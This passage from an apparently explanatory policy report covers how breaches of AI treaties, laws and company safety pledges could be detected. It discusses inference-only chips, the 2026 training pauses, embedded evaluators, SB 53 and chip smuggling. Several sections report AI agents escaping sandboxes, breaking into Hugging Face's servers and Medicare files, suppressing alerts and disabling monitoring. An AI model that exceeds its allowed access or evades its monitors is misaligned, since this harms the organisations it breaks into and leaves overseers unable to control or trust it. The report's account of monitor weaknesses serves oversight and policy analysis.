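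Sabotage may also only delay a project. Scher and colleagues cite the example of Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel. It destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept adding more. An AI developer can recover even faster if it has a copy of its model and other chips. Repeated attacks would also give it a reason to hide its chips or spread them among many sites. The bombing of Iran showed how much information inspectors can lose when a target shuts them out.

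Clear rules on sabotage could still be better than none, since a frightened government may attack whether or not a treaty permits it. MIRI's draft makes force a last resort, which at least obliges a government to try milder measures first when it has time. The draft's weakest part is probably the promise not to retaliate, because a government that believed it was innocent would have little reason to keep that promise after a rival bombed its data centre.

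### Chips that cannot train new models

Governments would have more time to respond if violators needed longer to resume a restricted activity. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing that governments stop the production of chips that can train advanced AI models. Manufacturers would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Some versions would also build one approved model permanently into the chip.

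Older chips that can train models would stay in use until there were enough new ones to replace them. Writing in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen and the statistician William Fithian, Holliday estimates that such a pause could last a decade or more. They would still allow some training-capable chips in internationally governed research centres, for declared and transparent work.

The main difference from MIRI's draft is what a violator has on the first day:

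| Arrangement | What the violator starts with | What it needs before training | Likely delay before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training-capable chips under monitoring | To evade or expel the monitors | Hours or days |
| Inference-only chips, after the old ones are gone | Chips that are impractical for training | To manufacture or smuggle training-capable chips | Probably years |
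| No AI chips and no factories for them | Neither | To rebuild the industry | A decade or more |

The estimate in the last row comes from Scher and colleagues, who considered eliminating AI chips and their supply chain. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. Inference-only chips would preserve most of that use while still making a violator wait for new hardware.

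The proposal relies on a supply chain that governments can control. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the machines depend on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Fithian thinks it would be very hard to build a rival supply chain in secret. He told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Running 100,000 H100s for that long at the slower rate would provide about 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although newer chips would have done more.

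The proposal would still require inspectors. Fithian concedes that the tools for verifying how existing chips are used need time to become reliable, and monitors would depend on those tools until the old chips were gone. They would also need an accurate count of the old chips. If the phase-out missed 1% of 20 million, a violator who collected those 200,000 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days, assuming the chips were as fast as H100s. A site with that many chips would be hard to power secretly, but it would eliminate most of the extra breakout time.

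Inference can also contribute to training. Researchers can improve a model by running many slightly altered copies and keeping the changes that help, which requires no training operations. This is usually very inefficient for large models, and it would not work on a chip with one model built into it. It could work on more flexible inference chips, and a long pause would give people time to improve the method.

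Better algorithms are an even greater threat to a ten-year pause. If the number of operations needed kept falling by a factor of three each year, after ten years only 16 H100s could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. Progress would probably be slower during the pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But Mint acknowledges that the pause could last only as long as gains in training efficiency allowed, and a ban on chips would not by itself stop the search for better algorithms.

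## Suspected breaches of AI commitments already in force

Governments have not adopted any of these proposals, but some domestic laws do bind AI companies. The companies have also made voluntary pledges that no regulator can enforce directly. Critics and officials have already accused companies of breaking both the laws and the pledges.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had pledged to slow or stop development of systems it could not make safe enough, and it said a pause in August put that pledge into action. A second escape led to another pause in September.

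| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down the container service it uses for training, and some work later resumes |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI lifts the hold on the largest run |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
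| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 22 October | Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, report further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed training |

The July date comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and most of the October dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

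According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, and only for the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued. A power meter outside the data centre would probably have shown heavy use whether or not OpenAI was keeping to the pause.

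OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, and its August post names no outsider who had to approve. A company that may end its own pause at any time would break a promise by secretly training during the pause or by resuming without the safeguards it had announced, but not simply by resuming. Only OpenAI's own staff were well placed to notice either kind of breach.

Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it closed. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which leaves open the possibility of a harder way.

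METR and Redwood had found other flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

The public did not learn that training had resumed until 22 days later. The operator in the first section's example needed less than 12 days to finish its halted run, so with the same delay, a monitoring party that relied on company announcements would have heard only after the run was finished.

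Anthropic also paused some work that summer. On 31 August it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered other organisations' systems. No regulator had the power to decide when Anthropic could resume, and METR began investigating the incidents only afterwards.

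OpenAI's new internal procedure is much faster than anything in the draft treaties. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the people who must order the pause work for the company it would delay. The monitoring can also fail. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

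### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same promise and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to keeping this commitment. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data or legally privileged material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic also withholds model architecture, though the company says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it.

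OpenAI announced four pilot projects on 16 November. Their terms differ a great deal:

| Evaluator | Length and staff | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early stage | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
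| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
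| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is the source for most of the OpenAI terms. The evaluators' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, confirm the length of their projects. Zvi welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Under these terms, the evaluators could do excellent work without learning whether the company had kept to a pause.

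Apollo also has limited freedom to follow up a tip. It may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to reveal secret training would therefore risk exposure. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal but not what the employee said.

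OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. These are fair points about a first attempt, but they don't explain why Altman promised more in September.

Three OpenAI safety employees lost their jobs in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the three employees' former colleagues may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

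Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer, but the researchers described these problems themselves.

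The evaluators' independence also varies. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has publicly argued against such commercial ties.

The reported terms let evaluators inform the company and, within limits, the public, but they mention no duty to inform a regulator. If METR saw Anthropic break a pledge, it could publish that finding, but any official response would depend on whether a law also applied.

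### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The complaint against Google concerned a missing document, so anyone could see the evidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assessed severe risks from their models and how much outsiders, such as governments, took part in those assessments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card 22 days later and a fuller report at the end of April. Journalists and AI policy specialists complained within weeks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

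Google said it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had passed rigorous safety checks. It had earlier said the March release was "experimental" and it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reports and left unclear whether they covered experimental releases. But Google let the public use the model before publishing the report, so the report came too late to help anyone decide whether the release was safe.

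The complaint led to no known official action, and no regulator was responsible for enforcing the pledge. The companies could have prevented much of the argument by promising a report no later than the day the public first gains access.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

California has since turned some company promises into legal duties. Its law SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

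On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. Within a week The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group argued that at that level the framework required extra safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

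OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were meant for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, although it had measured this only indirectly.

Both sides relied on published documents, so the dispute is about wording, much like the argument over Soviet telemetry. Here, though, OpenAI wrote the rule it was accused of breaking. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If courts accept the developer's reading whenever the text is unclear, vague frameworks will be safer for companies than precise ones.

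The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No official finding on the allegation appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### California's lawsuit

In response to the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

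*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and says the company's safety promises were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responds that every major AI developer has had similar problems, and that it has published detailed reports and cooperated with Bonta's office.

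A regulator may be unable to make a company keep a voluntary safety pledge, but it may be able to penalise the company for misleading people with one. The regulator must then show what the company said and that the statement was misleading, which is easier when the pledge was specific.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, less than the cost of renting 10,000 H100 chips for half a day at the price used in the previous section. The court could count many more violations. The state's other requests would probably matter more to OpenAI. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), California wants the judge to order changes in how the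 company works and to make it surrender any profits from the risky practices.

California may also have some say over when training resumes. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state's attorney general said he had secured safety concessions when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these concessions cover decisions such as how quickly to resume training after an incident. If a court agreed, the attorney general could challenge a decision that OpenAI has so far made alone.

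### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. No treaty limited what the agent could do, so this was a security incident rather than a treaty breach. It still shows how long a company can take to notice and report what its own system has done.

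The months alone are enough to set limits on each delay:

| Stage | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI learning of it | 32 days | 91 days |
| From OpenAI learning of it to telling Australia | 10 days | 40 days |
| Total | 72 days | 101 days |

There may be a good reason for part of the second delay, since a company needs time to find out which files an agent opened. OpenAI was also reviewing a lot of past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

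*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes an American bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a similar deadline had applied to this incident and run from the day OpenAI learned of it, Australia would have heard one to five weeks sooner. The deadline would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the incident. It could also discourage a company from looking closely at its records, unless the law required regular reviews.

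California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it defines such incidents narrowly, and an AI agent reading a foreign government's files might not qualify. The law also doesn't require the developer to tell that government. An AI agreement between countries would need to specify who must receive a warning and how soon.

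### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests how to meet these duties and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

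The Commission's powers resemble the steps in an arms control procedure. An independent scientific panel can alert it to a risky model. The Commission can then demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model, for which it can ask for the source code. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

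No fine or order to withdraw a model under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the Commission may have asked companies for information without announcing it. The absence of penalties is therefore weak evidence about whether companies are complying and whether the Commission is willing to act.

These powers are strongest once a developer offers a model in Europe. It is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company in California is still training or uses only internally, as was the case in the escapes of 2026.

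### Smuggled chips

The United States has been enforcing its limits on chip exports to China for longer, and has obtained convictions. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators found that more than $50 million in payments to them came from China.

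$160 million would buy about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. They could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a week, although the authorities seized some of the goods before they left.

The guilty pleas establish a breach of American law, whereas the complaints against Google and OpenAI remain unproven. Even with shipping papers, bank records and courts that could compel people to answer, investigators needed several months to stop the shipments. The public learned of the case about seven months after the last shipment. Prosecuting a smuggler also does not recover the chips that have already arrived.

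The case was about a buyer's access to chips and does not show what anyone in China did with them. China had never agreed to the limits, so the smuggling was not a breach by China. On the day the Justice Department announced the pleas, President Trump said he would allow NVIDIA to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The smuggling was still a crime, but other governments could reasonably wonder how dangerous the US government thought the chips were.

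### Could anyone identify a breach of the White House Accord?

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord sets no limit on compute, training or deployment, so a company could resume any training run without breaching it.

Trump's AI safety pact describes four layers of controls, but its signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt them. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official whose team negotiated binding security agreements with companies says government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has violated them. The pact uses "will" only in a promise to meet regularly about standards.

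This is a little too harsh. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". And some of the controls are specific enough for an observer to check whether they exist:

| Control | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|
| "Robust" internal controls on models | Having none at all; the accord does not define "robust" |
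| An internal team that checks the controls | The lack of a team, which employees would notice |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | No auditor or evaluator, or one that the company controls |
| An independent committee of the board | No committee, or one that receives no reports |

The accord itself sets no deadline for hiring an auditor or for the board committee's compliance review, so a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one. The president's AI task force later added deadlines for both, which make such delays easier to notice.

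It is much harder to tell whether the controls work. The first is meant to stop models from hacking into other systems. If a model did so next year, the controls would have failed, but the company could still say that it had implemented them as promised. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two auditors could examine similar companies and reach opposite conclusions. Testing is also an immature science. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often give little indication of how a model will behave outside the test.

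The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish them. OpenAI says its four pilot projects support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A regulator could accuse a company of deceiving the public if it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. But it would be hard to say that a company had broken the accord if it hired an auditor for six weeks to look at a single set of tests.
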